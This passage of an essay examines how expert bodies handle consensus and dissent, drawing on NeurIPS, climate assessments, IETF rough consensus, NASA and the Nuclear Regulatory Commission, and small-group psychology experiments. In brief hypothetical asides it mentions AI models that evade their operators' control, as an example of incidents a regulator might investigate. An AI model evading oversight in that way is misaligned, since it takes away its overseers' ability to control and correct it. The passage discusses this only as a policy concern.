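Consensus may also help experts persuade governments to act. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford distinguishes producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus on what it implies. Many people produce evidence about AI, and the International AI Safety Report summarises it, but he thinks no institution is properly forming a consensus. He considers the AI summits too political to do so. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, went to the first summit with a warning about the full range of AI risks, while her successor, J.D. Vance, told the 2025 summit in Paris, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity."

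More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and Bommasani believes the conference's size and reputation would make its conclusions credible. He proposes testing the idea cheaply with a year-round working group, a special track for policy papers, and debates combined with surveys before and after the conference. The surveys would measure how far researchers already agree, which most joint statements don't do.

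He wants to start with narrow questions. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers haven't agreed on which methods qualify. President Biden's executive order set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good proxy for risk. Scientists could say which tests are reliable and what they cost, and leave politicians to decide how much of a burden to impose.

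Bommasani expects some colleagues to object that policy is outside the conference's scope. He answers that its peer review already helps to form scientific consensus, that it already invites papers on AI regulation, and that its scope has always grown. He also responds to the charge that AI researchers are too divided. Climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, he says, and people who disagree about the largest questions can still agree on better ways to measure things or reduce their uncertainty. For example, researchers who disagree about how dangerous openly released models are can agree to measure the *marginal* risk, the danger such a model adds to what people could already do without it.

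This is persuasive for the questions he chose, but they are some of the easier ones. He concedes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change often focused on numerical estimates of expected outcomes, because its authors could agree on those, and may therefore have played down extreme possibilities. He adds that AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks. So a leading advocate of consensus accepts much of the critics' third step, that bodies seeking agreement soften what they say about severe and uncertain risks.

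Bommasani's proposal has another drawback for minorities. He argues that rival efforts to form a consensus may do harm by fragmenting what should be a collective view. But if NeurIPS became the one recognised voice of AI science and set a concern aside, the people who held it would find it harder to be heard elsewhere. He also acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on industry funding and has company researchers among its leaders. He thinks it can manage these ties much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That may be optimistic, because a conference can't avoid its funders the way a reviewer can decline a paper that poses a conflict.

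The claim that unity brings influence rests mostly on historical examples. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) gives three. In 1975, biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California to set standards for research that combined DNA from different organisms, and their openness helped inform policymakers. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete goals, built ties with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, and Stix and Maas think they missed a chance to get politicians interested in responsible development.

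Three cases chosen to illustrate a point can't show how often unity works. In the missile example, the scientists united to campaign against missile systems they opposed, which didn't require every expert to agree. A dissenting minority can organise in the same way, and several have in AI policy.

### What hearing about agreement does to people

Climate researchers have tested directly whether news of a scientific consensus changes minds. In the largest international test, Većkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, analysed answers from 10,527 people. They first asked participants what share of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The average guess was 85%, about 12 percentage points too low. They then showed each participant one of three messages at random:

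- 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening.
- The same message, plus a sentence saying that 88% of climate scientists agree it is a crisis.
- 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day (the control group).

After a short distraction about a science fiction film, participants gave a new estimate and answered questions about their own views. The effects below are differences between the first message and the control, in standard deviations, so 0.5 is half the typical spread between people.

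| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how far scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for more public action | 0.02 |

Participants learned what scientists think and moved their own beliefs slightly in that direction, but the study didn't detect any increase in their support for action. The large effect on their estimates of scientific agreement is probably due in part to memory, because they had just read the 97% figure they were asked to estimate. However, other studies have detected this effect days or weeks later, so recall of a figure they had just read doesn't fully explain it.

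The message didn't backfire among people on the political right or those who distrusted climate scientists. Their estimates moved more than other people's, apparently because they started further from the truth. This is a reason to tell people about a consensus on a politically divisive subject.

But the samples were not representative. Researchers recruited mostly through social media, mailing lists and personal contacts, and 68% of participants had a university degree. Each participant saw one message once, and a single question measured their support for action. The study also did not test officials, who are the intended audience of most AI reports.

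The second message is especially relevant to AI. Adding the 88% figure did not further increase worry or support. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that 88% may be too low to convince people, although participants also had a fairly accurate idea of the figure beforehand. In Field's survey, just over three-quarters of AI experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and far fewer agreed on anything more specific. If 88% is too low to change opinion, an accurate message about agreement among AI experts would probably have little effect. A panel might be tempted to hide its disagreement to get a higher number, but it would then be reporting a consensus that didn't exist.

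A warning's topic may matter more than how many experts support it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes tests of AI warnings on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, warnings about risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and warnings about existential risk had the least. The tests compared themes and didn't mention expert agreement, so they can't show whether a consensus would have made the warnings about existential risk more effective.

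### Manufactured doubt

Some dissent is insincere, which makes it harder to justify publishing all of it. In 2010 the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described how industries paid for or promoted doubts about established science to delay regulation. Tobacco companies, for example, funded studies that questioned the link between smoking and lung cancer. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, argue that such dissent can damage science as well as policy, because it forces scientists to answer endless unhelpful objections and makes them afraid to study some subjects or to defend their conclusions as firmly as the evidence warrants.

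Biddle and Leuschner's main example is the "hockey stick", a 1998 graph by Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes that shows temperatures rising sharply in the twentieth century. In 2003, two critics who were not climate scientists claimed that the graph rested on bad data, but they had used an incorrect version of the data set. In 2005 they argued that a statistical convention had produced the shape. Biddle and Leuschner reply that the critics' own method had treated the pattern that represented global warming as noise and discarded it.

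Politicians used the criticism anyway. Senator James Inhofe cited the first paper against a climate bill. In 2005 Congressman Joe Barton wrote to the three scientists demanding, among other things, lists of Mann's funding sources, his computer code and details of his work for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Mann had to seek legal advice and lost research time. Much of this account comes from Mann's own book, so it is partly one-sided. Still, it shows that fear can silence people who hold the majority view as well as dissenters.

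Harmful dissent is difficult to tell from useful dissent. When the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, offered scientists $10,000 for results that contradicted a climate assessment, the obvious complaints were that it wanted a particular answer and had political motives. Biddle and Leuschner reject both as general tests for harmful dissent. Scientists often try to obtain a particular result, and wanting money or fame can lead some of them to pursue useful ideas that others neglect. Dissent from people who care nothing for the truth is probably harmful, but outsiders can rarely prove that someone doesn't care about it.

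Biddle and Leuschner focus instead on research standards and on who suffers if the dissenters are wrong. In their account, dissent is harmful, roughly, when it breaks a field's accepted standards in a way that protects producers from the cost of needless regulation and leaves the public to bear a severe danger. *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, a later critique, defines harmful dissent mainly as skewed science combined with effective publicity, and holds that agendas and severe consequences only make such dissent easier.

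Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, call targeting dissent as an obstacle to policy "both misguided and dangerous." Their book *The Fight Against Doubt* finds problems with the criteria others have proposed for identifying bad dissent. If the criteria are unreliable, people who use them will also punish useful dissent. In *Scientific dissent and public policy*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann (2013) point out how much science relies on disagreement to expose faulty methods and unjustified assumptions.

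The experience of Michael Siegel, a tobacco researcher, suggests that the danger is real. Anti-smoking groups had good reason to fear manufactured doubt, but Siegel was an ally who had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, he says that when he criticised these groups for exaggerating the immediate effects of second-hand smoke, colleagues called him a traitor, accused him of taking tobacco money and expelled him from a policy discussion list. This is his own account, but the list's managers told him in writing that they had removed him.

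Miller tries to defend the distinction by counting dissent as inappropriate if it arises from a politically illegitimate process, imposes the risks of error unjustly and demands a standard of evidence outside the accepted range. These conditions suit tobacco fairly well, but they work badly for AI catastrophes, because there is no accepted range of standards. Casper and colleagues disagree with their opponents about how much evidence regulators should require, and each side could use the third condition to disqualify the other.

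Companies have money at stake in AI policy, so it is reasonable to look for manufactured doubt. But tobacco companies disputed a finding that researchers had already established, and AI researchers have no comparable finding about the probability of a catastrophe. Until they do, it seems safer to answer dissenters' arguments and require them to disclose their funding than to decide who deserves to be heard. People who warn of catastrophe should disclose their funding too, since many of them also have institutional backers.

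### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

Stix and Maas propose a less demanding form of consensus, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure without settling why it is right. The term comes from constitutional law, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known example. This kind of agreement suits disputes over urgent issues when nobody expects a resolution soon.

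They wrote for researchers divided between the near-term and long-term effects of AI, a division that largely matches the one between AI ethics and fear of extinction. They suggested four areas in which the two groups could cooperate: the publication of potentially dangerous research, military AI, disinformation, and technology that lets authorities manipulate what people see and believe. Both groups could support the same law limiting this last technology, since one might worry about today's surveillance and the other about a future government using it to make its values permanent.

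This avoids some of the problems with ordinary consensus. Members don't have to sign a joint estimate of the probability of catastrophe, as the experts in the earlier example did, so no individual estimate is lost. They can keep disagreeing in public, and if they do, the agreement won't hide their differences.

But this kind of agreement protects only part of what a minority wants. A measure passes because several groups want it, so a measure that only one group wants gets no support from the others. People who fear extinction could join a coalition for incident reporting, but could not persuade it to support a halt to AI development. Chen's campaigners could get audits from the same coalition, but not limits on employers' power. An agreement between these two groups does nothing for the sceptics, who may oppose the measure whatever the reasons for it.

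The dispute also tends to come back when someone has to apply the measure. For example, both groups might support a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, but the regulator might have the resources to investigate only 100 of the 1,000 reports it receives. One group wants it to investigate discrimination in hiring, and the other wants it to investigate models that evaded their operators' control. The groups reached agreement by leaving that question out, so an official will have to decide without their guidance, probably with less public attention than the law received.

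Stix and Maas acknowledge such weaknesses. They call the approach a stopgap and warn that an agreement may break down without notice, since nobody has worked out how far it extends. Settling early on one policy may also cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer another. Some people even reject the claim that AI is urgent enough to justify setting the argument aside. Stix and Maas worry most about agreement on a vague principle, such as that developers should act responsibly, which would hide the disagreement without producing any action. They therefore want these agreements to stay close to concrete measures.

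Postponing a dispute can help. If two groups disagree about how often models evade control, a few years of incident reports could give them better evidence to argue from. But incident reports can't settle whether a regulator should care more about a biased hiring system today or a small chance of disaster later, so delaying that dispute favours whoever runs the regulator in the meantime. Delay is also much less useful to people who expect the disaster within a few years.

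## The case for agreements that keep dissent on the record

A group can act without claiming that all its members agree. When the US Supreme Court is split, the majority's ruling is binding, and dissenting justices can publish their reasons alongside it. Supporters of recorded dissent want expert panels and standards committees to do something similar. They accept that somebody has to choose a test or a threshold, and that waiting for unanimity would give every member a veto. But they want the published text to show who disagreed and why, so that people who use or revise it later can still consider the losing argument.

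### Agreeing on the process

John Beatty, who described how experts mask their disagreements, later developed an alternative with Alfred Moore. *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (Beatty and Moore, 2010) argues that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists. In their view, a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and deliberation improves when it includes a minority that the others can't dismiss. They think demanding near-unanimity damages both the deliberation and its transparency, presumably because it gives the group a reason to pressure the minority or leave its views out of the report.

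They call their alternative "deliberative acceptance". As Miller describes it in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, all the members agree that the deliberation was adequate, so they let a theory stand as the group's view.

In the earlier example, nine experts on a committee put the probability of a disaster at 1% and one put it at 30%. The committee's report could give both figures, explain that the tenth expert relies on a worrying test result, and add that all ten think the committee examined that result properly. The tenth expert could sign this report without endorsing the 1%. A government reading it would know that the case for the precaution depends largely on one test, and could pay someone to repeat it.

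The proposal still requires members to agree about the process, though not about the answer, and a dissenter may withhold that agreement too. Someone who thinks the chair cut the discussion short can't honestly sign a statement that the discussion was adequate. A stubborn member could also refuse to sign to win concessions. Miller concludes that the proposal's realistic prospects "remain to be seen".

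Recording dissent might at least give interested parties less reason to manufacture doubt. Miller cites the philosopher Kirstin Borgerson, who argues that they would have less reason to do this if people separated the certainty needed for action from the certainty needed for knowledge. A company that pays for doubts about a danger gains little if the regulator can publish those doubts and act anyway. Miller answers that researchers still need a way to decide when they may stop answering a critic who never gives up.

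### What a single answer leaves out

Andy Stirling, who has studied and served on British science advisory committees, recommends "plural and conditional" advice in *Keep it complex* (2010). Such advice presents several reasonable interpretations of the evidence and states the assumptions and values behind each. Experts may disagree, for example, because one asks whether a product is safe and another asks whether it is worse than what people already use. A committee that negotiates a single answer hides that its members were answering different questions.

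Stirling compares 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave very narrow ranges of uncertainty or none at all. But equally authoritative results differed by many orders of magnitude, and their ranges overlapped so much that they could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. An official who read only one of the studies could easily think the matter was settled.

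He gives the example of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates and publishes its members' contrasting recommendations but still reaches a decision. The committee has some advantages over a panel on AI risk, because it votes on a single number, it meets again within weeks, and later economic data give some indication of whose forecasts were better.

Another of Stirling's examples is closer to AI policy. In 2003 he sat on a British scientific review of genetically modified crops, which reported gaps in knowledge and divergent views and gave the technology "neither a red nor a green light". He says this openness helped supporters and critics work together because neither side had to be declared wrong. But the committee's minutes also documented covert attempts to damage his career, and he knew of no other British science advisory committee whose minutes recorded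 such attempts. Seven years later, nobody had repeated this experiment in openness.

Officials may also resist plural advice that the politicians they serve would welcome. In an earlier project, Stirling and his colleagues mapped how leading advisers ranked policies on modified crops under different assumptions. Several civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use", but Mo Mowlam, the responsible minister, was pleased to see the alternatives laid out. This is weak evidence, since it is one minister's reaction and Stirling is describing his own work, but it is a reason not to rely on officials' accounts of what ministers want.

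A report that recorded every disagreement would be unreadable, so someone has to decide which ones matter. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) offer a framework for this in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*. They write mainly about people who label training data, look for dangerous behaviour in models or draw up rules for how models should behave. They are concerned about "perspectival homogenization", in which some part of this work unjustifiably removes or weakens relevant disagreement.

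Data labelling is the simplest case. Suppose ten people judge whether two online comments are hateful. All ten say the first is, and six say the second is. If the developer records only the majority's verdict, both comments get the same label, and later users of the data can't tell that the second was a close call. The four who disagreed may also have known the most about the group the comment was aimed at.

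Fazelpour and Fleisher divide decisions about handling disagreement into three stages. Before the work starts, its organisers should ask whether disagreement is likely to improve the result and whose views they need. During the work, they have to arrange the discussion so that people can challenge each other without taking too much time or causing too much friction. Afterwards, they must decide what to record and how to communicate it.

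They argue that disagreement is most useful when a task is complex or uncertain, or requires knowledge that only some people have, and that it adds little to routine tasks. They hold that it matters for factual questions as well as subjective ones, contrary to a common assumption. For example, testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is a factual exercise, but it draws on several kinds of expertise, and an expert in one may notice a danger that the others miss.

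Disagreement can also be evidence about a system's reliability. If a well-informed colleague trusts a system much less than you do, that is usually a reason to lower your own confidence, even before you hear their reasons. Those reasons matter too, because a conclusion is better supported when people reach it by different routes than when they all follow the same one. A good record therefore includes people's reasons as well as how many held each view.

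The framework is harder to apply to a committee than to a data set. Storing ten labels takes almost no space, but a minister will read only a limited number of pages. The framework also protects only *relevant* disagreement, and the person who judges relevance may be the chair the dissenters distrust.

### How rough consensus is meant to work

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has the most developed method for dealing with objections in technical work. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), better known as RFC 7282, explains the reasoning behind it. The IETF has no formal membership, so anyone may take part and raise an objection, and it would be hard to say who was entitled to vote.

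Resnick advises a chair to ask whether anyone can't live with a proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone is happy with it, since someone will always be unhappy. The group then examines the reasons and may change the text, persuade the objector that the problem is minor, or conclude that fixing a real shortcoming would require giving up too much. The chair may declare rough consensus over a continuing objection only after this examination. The objector must get an explanation and can appeal.

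The number of supporters is supposed to count for little in rough consensus. In one example, a few participants object that a new protocol will congest the network and has no mechanism for slowing down when it does. Nobody replies to them, and a hundred people then write that the document is ready. The group still doesn't have rough consensus, because it may knowingly dismiss an objection but may not ignore it.

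In the other case, about half a dozen experts are doing the work, and one of them wants to replace a familiar algorithm with a more elegant one. The others explain that the familiar algorithm works well and is less risky. The objector then recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, to demand the change. When the chair asks whether they have any new information, none of them answers. The chair may still declare rough consensus for keeping the familiar algorithm, despite a majority of about twenty to one against it.

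This prevents a company from winning by sending more people, which would be a useful protection in AI standards work, where large companies can afford to send many. But it also gives the chair a lot of power, and a chair who misjudged the hundred newcomers could dismiss a widespread and well-founded concern. Resnick calls the second case the most controversial and admits that an appeals body would find it incredibly difficult to sort out.

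Resnick also argues that if objectors stop arguing because they are tired, the problem they raised is still open and the group still has to answer it. Likewise, if two opponents agree to drop their objections to each other's proposals, the group has two unsolved problems instead of one. Under the ISO/IEC definition, by contrast, exhausting an objector can be enough to produce consensus.

But RFC 7282 describes principles and does not bind anyone. In it, Resnick also complained that the IETF was "quite often" letting the majority win without considering minority concerns.

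### An objection to an undiscovered flaw

A dispute that began in 2025 shows how these principles work under pressure. As in the debate about AI catastrophes, the objectors fear a failure that nobody has yet observed.

The dispute concerns TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Quantum computers may eventually break the encryption it has relied on, so engineers are adding newer algorithms, including ML-KEM. A hybrid version combines an old algorithm with ML-KEM, so recorded traffic stays secret as long as one of the two remains secure. Some participants also wanted a specification for ML-KEM alone, partly because some government security rules require it. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein and others objected that this would remove, for no good reason, a backup that adds little overhead.

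In April 2025, the chairs of the TLS working group declared rough consensus to adopt the draft as a basis for further work. Bernstein appealed. The response from the IETF's steering group, *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (IESG, 2025), found no failure of process in how his complaint had been handled and declined to rule directly on the adoption. On November 1, the area director Paul Wouters reviewed the decision at the steering group's request and upheld it. In his message, in the IETF (2025) mailing-list archive, he counted 23 people in favour, 6 against and 1 ambivalent.

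Wouters also answered the main objections. He wrote that ML-KEM had no known basic flaw and that hybrids add some complexity. The draft would carry a "not recommended" marking, and publishing it would let the IETF put its warnings where engineers would read them. These answers are roughly what Resnick asks for. But Wouters concluded that the case against publication seemed to rest on "personal opinions of risk and trust" that not all participants accepted as facts. A worry about an undiscovered flaw can hardly rest on anything else. If a chair can dismiss it for that reason, a chair can dismiss any warning about an unprecedented failure.

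Bernstein complained on his blog, cr.yp.to (2025), that Wouters had reached a conclusion within hours of the steering group's public request and had dodged Bernstein's procedural objections. This is one party's account, but other messages suggest that headcounts mattered more than they should have. When an objector asked how the chairs had established consensus, an area director replied on an IETF mailing list that it was clear from "the 67 responses", the vast majority of them favourable.

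Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, reports that the working group's first attempt to approve the draft for publication ended without consensus in December 2025, so the objectors delayed it. After a third attempt, the chairs declared rough consensus on July 19, 2026, putting support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, one of the chairs replied that the emails were public and that the chairs would not release any further analysis.

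Ivezic, a security consultant, thinks the decision was defensible but criticises the chairs for publishing a fraction without showing how they reached it. The objections led the chairs to add a clearer explanation of the marking and a passage on a weakness involving random numbers. One earlier critic said the new draft had resolved his technical objections, but another cryptographer, Tanja Lange, wrote shortly before the declaration that none of hers had been addressed.

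The objectors got a delay and better warnings, but not the outcome they wanted. Anyone can read what they wrote and compare it with the replies, which is more than most committees allow. But the record doesn't include the chairs' own reasoning at the last step, which an outsider would need to tell whether the objectors lost on the arguments or only because they had fewer votes.

### Four American procedures

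Several American institutions let individuals put a dissent on record, but they differ in who may use the procedure and what follows.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, let members of a study committee add a minority statement to its report before it is published. Only committee members can do this. In 2002, most members of a committee on fuel-economy standards concluded that a shift to smaller and lighter cars had probably caused between 1,300 and 2,600 extra traffic deaths in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, published a dissent in an appendix, arguing that the relationship was too poorly understood to support that conclusion. The report was still published, and readers could compare the two arguments. However, no one has to reply to a minority statement, and people who read only the summary may never see it.

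NASA strengthened its procedure for handling dissent after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 and investigators criticised how managers had handled engineers' worries about damage to the wing. People working on a NASA project can formally dissent from a decision. If time allows, the two sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on and their differing positions, and send it to the next level of management. That manager's decision goes to the dissenter and into the project's records, though these are mainly internal. The dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. The rules call for a timely review, since some decisions can't wait for weeks.

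In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They recorded their dissent but didn't appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery came back safely, but that is weak evidence of who was right, because a safe return would have been 98% likely even if the chance of disaster had been as high as 1 in 50.

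The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a Differing Professional Opinions process for staff who disagree with it on technical matters. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers it perhaps the most instructive model for a future government AI project. A panel of three reviews each case, ideally with members who have relevant expertise and work outside the dissenter's chain of command. Dissenters who want to remain anonymous can have a surrogate represent them, and any dissenter can appeal the decision.

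Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the process in 2013. He argued that the plant should not operate until its owner showed it could withstand shaking from newly studied faults nearby. The agency rejected his view, and it rejected his appeal more than a year after his original filing. It also released the documents, so outsiders could check its reasons. The case shows that the process can produce a full answer, but it was slow, and the plant kept running in the meantime.

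The State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971 during the Vietnam War, lets the department's American employees challenge foreign policy. The Policy Planning Staff, which works for the secretary of state, handles the messages, and the department's rules have called for a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. The department does not normally publish the messages or the replies.

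In July 2021, 23 employees at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Taliban were advancing quickly and to urge faster evacuation. The White House announced evacuation flights for some Afghans a day later, probably too soon for the message to have caused this. Kabul fell in mid-August. When Congress demanded the message, Secretary of State Antony Blinken resisted, saying disclosure would discourage future dissenters, but he eventually let members of a House committee read a redacted copy.

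Blinken is right that publishing dissent has a drawback. People may write more frankly if only their superiors will read what they write, and a named dissenter is easier to punish. But if the dissent stays confidential, outsiders can't tell whether anyone took the warning seriously. Publishing the dissent and the reply without the dissenter's name would avoid part of the problem, though colleagues in a small technical team can often guess who wrote it.

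Formal protection does not remove the fear of retaliation. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that this fear has often deterred people from using dissent channels, and that retaliation has occasionally happened even though most agencies forbid it. In 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, lost his post after sending a telegram in which his staff protested against their government's silence about killings in East Pakistan.

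Counting the dissents that succeeded wouldn't show how well these procedures work. A low success rate might mean that managers don't listen, or that they fix serious problems before anyone needs to file a dissent. The individual cases show that a recorded dissent can get a serious answer, but they offer much less evidence that it changes the decision.

### New panels on AI

Expert panels on AI face the same choices. The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts, whose working rules are in Implementing Regulation 2025/454. The panel can alert the European Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Dissent on such a panel matters most when an alert fails to pass. If eleven members of a group of twenty opposed an alert and nine wanted one, publishing only the alerts that passed would leave out the nine members'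 reasons, which would be useful to the AI Office even if it decided not to act.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and summarises research for governments every year. It can't issue binding rules, so its members have less need to agree on one position than a standards committee does. But a short summary leaves little room to describe disagreement. Most diplomats won't see a dissent in a technical annex, so recording it there would do little to prevent masking. The members would have to explain in the summary itself where they disagree and why.

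### Filing an objection away

A dissent procedure can make dissent routine and therefore easier to ignore. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous might once have argued with colleagues until they delayed the release. If there is a form for objections, the engineer may submit that instead, be thanked by a manager, and see the release go ahead on schedule. The company can then cite the form as proof that it listens. If the engineer keeps objecting, the manager can say that the objection has already gone through the proper channel.

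This is most likely with what Hastings-Woodhouse calls a reporting mechanism, which informs leaders that someone disagrees but places little obligation on them to respond. A resolution mechanism, such as the nuclear agency's panel, requires the disagreement to be worked through. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that agencies tend to use resolution mechanisms for technical dissents, and recommends that a government AI project have one open to both employees and contractors.

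Even a reasoned reply may change nothing if work continues while the panel deliberates. A review lasting several months is of little use to someone who objects to a model due for release next week. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes going further and letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run. That person would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve any extension. Toyota similarly lets its factory workers pull a cord to stop the production line when they suspect a fault.

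Under such a rule, the concern has an effect before anyone has judged its merits, and the people who want to continue have to make their case quickly. That reverses the burden of proof that critics of consensus complain about. It also makes room for sabotage, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges, and for honest mistakes. The time lost depends heavily on how long a halt can last without approval. If a hundred employees each stopped a run once a year for no good reason, the project would lose a little over four days if each stop lasted an hour, but it would never run if each stop lasted a week.

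Similarly, Hastings-Woodhouse would require a board supermajority before a project moves to a riskier stage. If a board of nine needs two-thirds to proceed, four members can block the move, whereas they would lose under simple majority rule. A lone dissenter still couldn't block it, and the same four members could also hold up a useful system for bad reasons.

Most advisory panels have no training run to stop, but they can make a dissent harder to ignore by recording what evidence would reopen the question. The expert who estimated a 30% risk might name a test result that would support the estimate, and the committee might agree to meet again if anyone obtains it. The other nine could agree to this without conceding anything in advance, and the dissenter would not have to restart the argument from the beginning. This only works for dangers that give some warning, because the committee will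 reopen the question too late if the first clear evidence is the disaster itself.

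## What group experiments and climate assessments show

Critics of consensus assume that a group seeking agreement tends to overlook what only a few members know. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s by giving small groups a decision to make and controlling what each member knows. Outside the laboratory, the most closely studied case is the UN climate panel's treatment of sea-level rise.

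### Facts that only one member knows

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people have to decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different exonerating fact. Each person therefore has two reasons to convict and one to acquit, but together they have three reasons to acquit and only two to convict. Psychologists call this a "hidden profile" because the best answer becomes visible only when members combine what they know separately.

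Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had students read about three candidates for student body president and then choose one in groups of four. Candidate A was the best, in the sense that his full profile contained the most qualities that other students had rated as desirable. In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In others, the experimenters divided A's good points and his main rival's bad points among the members, so that each of them saw only a few:

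| | Candidate A (good / neutral / bad points) | Candidate B (good / neutral / bad points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 8 / 4 / 4 | 4 / 8 / 4 |
| What each member read | 2 / 4 / 4 | 4 / 5 / 1 |

Of the 18 groups that had read everything, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups with partial profiles, only 18% did, although the members of each group held all the information between them and knew that their descriptions might differ. Discussion didn't correct the error. In the groups described in the table, the share of members who preferred B rose from 61% before they talked to 75% afterwards. All seven groups with partial profiles that chose A included at least two members who already preferred him.

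Later experiments confirmed the pattern. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) gives two correlations from the same analysis. The proportion of unshared facts that a group mentioned correlated at 0.56 with the quality of its decision, accounting for about 31% of the variation. The extent to which the discussion concentrated on unshared facts correlated at only 0.25, accounting for about 6%. Mentioning more of the unshared facts seems to matter more than spending more of the discussion on them.

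A group can reach the wrong conclusion even if nobody conceals anything. Suppose each of the three people judging the suspect has a 60% chance of mentioning any fact they know. The chance that at least one of them mentions a given incriminating fact, which all three know, is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. For an exonerating fact, which only one of them knows, it is 60%. On average the group will hear about 1.9 incriminating facts and 1.8 exonerating ones, so the evidence will look evenly balanced to three people who were ready to convict when they arrived.

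Psychologists disagree about how much of the failure comes from the discussion itself. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, attribute most of it to faulty memory and the structure of the problem. A group loses a fact when everyone who knew it forgets it, which is more likely if only one person knew it. If this explanation is right, the experiments are less worrying for official committees, whose members can consult their documents.

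But Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of all groups would fail even if they exchanged every fact, because people judge new information by how well it fits the preference they arrived with. In an experiment they describe, 7% of groups that began by stating their preferences found the best answer, compared with 40% of groups that began with the facts. Many committees begin with preferences, since their members often arrive with positions that their employers or governments have already approved.

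### Members who disagree from the start

In Stasser and Titus's experiment, groups divided between B and C chose A, the best option, slightly less often than groups that mostly favoured B, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Stasser and Titus had expected the divided groups to do better because disagreement would bring out more facts.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested the idea more carefully. They asked 135 groups of three students to choose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. They formed the groups using the preferences students recorded after each had read a partial profile.

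| Members before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All prefer the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagree, and all are wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Disagree, and one is right | 42 | 62% |
| All have the full information | 19 | 100% |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts. Groups that agreed from the start talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one of these groups, the members stated their preferences, found that they matched, and finished without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

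Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong, which supports Mill's view that dissent is valuable for the debate it provokes. It helped more when one member was right, as Solomon would expect. The first effect is less certain. When every member was wrong, 12 of the 46 groups that disagreed succeeded, compared with 2 of the 28 that agreed, and this difference only just passes the usual statistical test. The second effect may be partly an artefact, because few students saw the best candidate's merits from a partial profile, and those who did may also have been unusually persuasive. However, Klocke (2007), in *Decision Making in Small Groups*, found that prior dissent improved decisions when the groups received no other help.

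All the groups in the pilot experiment had to decide unanimously, including those that succeeded, so the results give little support to the claim that a consensus rule itself suppresses information. Agreeing at the beginning hurt the groups, which is better evidence against choosing a committee whose members already think alike.

In *Quality of decision making and group norms* (2001), Postmes, Spears and Cihangir came closer to testing the effect of seeking agreement. They encouraged some groups to value consensus and others to value critical thought, then gave them a modified version of Stasser and Titus's task. The critical groups made better decisions, but the consensus norm did not improve decisions. Groups with the consensus norm also placed more value on facts that everyone already knew. This suggests that a chair who praises harmony can do damage even if the voting rules are sound.

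### Sincere dissenters and appointed ones

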